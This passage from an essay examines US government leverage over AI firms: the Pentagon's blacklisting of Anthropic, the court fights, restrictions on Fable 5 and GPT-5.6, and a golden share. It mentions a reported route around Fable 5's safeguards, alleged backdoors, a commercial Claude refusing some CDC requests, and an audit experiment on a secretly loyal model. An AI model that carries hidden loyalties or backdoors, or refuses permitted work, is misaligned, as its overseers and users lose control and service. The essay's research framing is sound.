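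The proposed large public stakes in AI companies could also make governments less accountable. Governments that get most of their income from oil often pay less attention to their citizens, because they don't depend on them for taxes. The same might happen to a government that got much of its income from AI companies.

No record of past cases shows how likely these scenarios are, and most require AI well beyond what armies now use. Exclusive access is the closest to existing practice. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, and The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. That is normal work for a spy agency and very different from a coup, but it would mean that a company and an intelligence service shared a powerful hacking tool that most of the people who oversee them couldn't examine.

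### Companies can seize power too

Supporters of public control reply that nobody elects the head of an AI company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate him or deny him funding. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for their opinions but doesn't stop a company from cutting off a customer for theirs. At least two of the five routes to power would work as well for a chief executive as for a president.

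A company's internal checks can also be weak. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the staff could force his return because the company couldn't operate without them. If AI replaced most of those employees, a chief executive would have much less reason to fear either the board or the staff.

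Still, a president who tried to seize power would already control much of the state, which a company would have to defeat. When private companies build AI and officials supervise them, each side can expose the other's abuses, but state ownership puts the developer and the supervisor under the same president.

The protection that courts and elections give depends on what happens when a company refuses something a government badly wants, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in February 2026.

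### The Pentagon's demand

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

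Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for tasks such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

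On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its usage restrictions.

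Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. By then agencies with no role in the dispute, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the housing finance regulator, had begun cutting off Claude.

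Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces act, within the law. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) made a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

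Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he held that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose human targets by itself, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance laws. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

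Both principles can hold at once. The Pentagon can decide it wants autonomous weapons and buy the AI from a company willing to provide it. Hegseth said at the February meeting that he had many other vendors. The principles conflict only if the government forces a company to sell or punishes it for refusing, or if a company tries to stop the military from buying elsewhere.

According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits on Claude's use. Any military would find such a requirement hard to accept, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. But the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch off a model the military had installed.

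Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than its public warnings about AI, because the company says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the refusal also won public admiration, and Michael complained that the company was using the negotiations for publicity. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade groups, whose members sell to the government and could be treated the same way, also filed in support.

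The dispute also showed that a contract is a weak safeguard against a government willing to use its other powers. Forethought recommended that AI companies use contract terms to limit dangerous government uses of AI, because a government can't change those terms alone. Anthropic's two restrictions covered robots that kill without human control and the surveillance of citizens, both of which appear in the coup scenarios. Hegseth couldn't rewrite Anthropic's contract, but he could threaten the company's other business and require different terms from every other supplier.

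### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin considered the older law, from 2010. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult the relevant officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

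The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Claude might contain backdoors (hidden ways in) and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. In court, the government backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

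The remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because it had criticized them in the press. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and violated the 2010 law. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

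Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security days before Hegseth called the company a danger. This point is weaker than it looks, since a military can depend on a product it has reason to distrust. Michael's email to Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, is harder to explain. He wrote that "we are very close here" on a new contract, and an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to keep trying to finish a deal.

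The federal appeals court in Washington considered the newer law, from 2018, and on April 8 refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse, the court weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

At the May 19 hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the government could simply stop buying Claude if it didn't trust it.

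The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation.

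Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas's concern has some basis. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution. A refusal in combat could be much more serious. But the government admits that other companies' models are just as hard to predict. The danger is therefore a good reason to test every model before relying on it, as the Pentagon already does, rather than to single out Anthropic.

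On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that a contractor is hostile. The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

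The government seemed likely to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the September ruling, but Lin's decision rejects the much wider bans on Anthropic's other business.

The courts limited the government, but slowly. Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's order, while the Supreme Court took less than eight weeks to rule against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Anthropic had enough money and other customers to fight for six months, but a smaller supplier might have accepted the Pentagon's terms in the first week.

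### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The Pentagon at least had to give a court its reasons, whereas officials left a much thinner public record when they restricted two new models that summer.

The Commerce Department imposed the June 12 restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 under export-control law, but it doesn't seem to have made the decision alone. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud-computing division had alerted officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its view, several agencies took part, probably including the National Security Agency, and improvised the process.

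Amazon had interests on both sides, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude to its own cloud customers but also develops competing models. Its warning may still have been right, because a cloud company sees how customers use a model and may well notice a problem before officials do. But the government gave no evidence or details in public, so outsiders couldn't check either Amazon's warning or Anthropic's reply that the problem was limited. The restriction was temporary, and it could have ended because Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or because officials decided they had overreacted.

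The administration had even less legal basis for asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners, a restriction that lasted 12 days. Because there was no order, officials didn't have to give written reasons, and OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court.

The delay was short and may have given the partners time to fix security holes before criminals could use the model to find them. Both episodes ended without the government taking control of a company, which is some evidence against the worst fears about state power.

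The harsher treatment of Anthropic looks suspicious because the company was suing the administration at the time. An innocent explanation is that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and it hadn't, while OpenAI cooperated from the start.

Independent testers could help decide between these explanations if officials told them in confidence how someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The testers could then try the method on competing models that were on sale in June. If it worked equally well on several of them and unlocked equally dangerous abilities, officials would have to explain why they restricted only Anthropic's model. If it worked only on Fable 5, the suspicion of political punishment would be much weaker.

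Secrecy has commercial effects too. The Cairo Review argues that unpredictable American intervention makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive, because the US government can't easily take them away. A foreign bank that lost access to its main AI system overnight would have good reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup, even if the restriction had been justified.

### A president's veto over a steel plant

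A government can also use power without a specific law by owning part of a company, as the American government does through its golden share in U.S. Steel. Federal law let the president block Nippon Steel's purchase of the company on national security grounds, so Nippon agreed to the share to get approval in June 2025. The share lets the president veto certain company decisions, including some plant closures.

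In September 2025 U.S. Steel told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs at their plant in November, though it planned to keep paying them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive in a call that Trump would use the golden share to stop the plan. The company reversed its decision in September.

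The workers had good reason to welcome this, though the plant may have been viable anyway, since the company announced in December that it would restart a blast furnace there to meet demand. Nippon also knew what rights came with the share when it accepted it. But it had agreed under pressure, and the administration used a power it had obtained for national security to overrule an ordinary business decision about a plant in an Illinois town.

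The share is also unusually personal, because U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterward. He doesn't have to hold a hearing or publish his reasons. A golden share in an AI company could let a president stop a dangerous release within hours, but it could also let him delay a model that criticized him. The company might never be able to prove why he did it.

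| Intervention | Who acted | Legal basis | Reasons given in public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite City plant, September 2025 | Lutnick, on Trump's behalf | A right attached to the golden share | None required | The plant kept working |
| Ban on Anthropic, February and March 2026 | Trump and Hegseth | Two procurement laws for the designation; none that Lin accepted for the wider bans | Social media posts, then a short memo disclosed in court | Courts disagreed on the designation; Lin blocked the wider bans |
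| Fable 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department, probably with other agencies | Export-control law | A suspected way around safeguards, without details | The restriction ended |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Administration officials | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | No published evidence | Broad launch after 12 days |

### Whether a clear law would help

In these four cases, the public learned most where Congress had specified what officials had to do. The 2010 procurement law defined the danger and listed the steps officials had to take, so Lin could check the Pentagon's conduct against both. When OpenAI agreed to an informal request, no judge had a reason to review it. A law requiring written findings before officials could delay a model would remove much of the secrecy around such requests.

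But a law can also make a dangerous power permanent. Congress passed both procurement laws to protect government systems from sabotage and similar threats, and Hegseth used them against an American company during a dispute over contract terms. If the September ruling stands, later secretaries of either party will be able to cite it. Later officials of either party could also use a new law that let them block any model posing an undefined "serious risk".

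The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how legal limits on executive power can weaken. Congress passed it to limit presidents' emergency powers and kept the right to end an emergency by a simple majority vote. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress couldn't overturn executive decisions in that way. Ending an emergency over a president's objection now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

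An AI law could avoid some of these problems by defining the danger narrowly, requiring officials to show their evidence to a judge within days, and having the power expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. The law would also have to block other ways of exerting the same control, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, because an official who finds the new procedure inconvenient might instead use export controls or pressure a company informally by phone.

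Congress can't rely on an independent agency to resist the president. After the Supreme Court's June decision on removing commissioners, the president could probably fire the head of a new AI regulator at will. The checks would have to come from people the president can't fire, such as judges, members of Congress and state officials. Buying military AI from several companies would also help, because no single company could then secretly control all the armed forces' systems.

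Congress could also settle the question behind the Pentagon dispute by deciding when the military may use AI to kill without human approval or to analyze data about Americans in bulk. That would respect Hegseth's principle better than an executive order to contractors, because elected legislators would set the limits. It would also address Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date. Congress could add that refusing to sell a product for a particular use doesn't by itself make a company a security risk.

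To judge whether such laws would restrain a government, researchers could look at how often officials follow the required steps, whether they obey court rulings against them, and whether they treat a company that criticizes the president the same as one that donates to his allies. The European Commission's first decisions under the AI Act will allow a comparison with Washington's informal methods.

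Researchers can test some safeguards against a coup before anyone attempts one. One team could train a model to be secretly loyal to a made-up official, and another could try to find the loyalty without knowing what to look for. If skilled auditors usually failed, neither a company nor a government could safely put comparable models in charge of weapons, even if Congress had written the law well.
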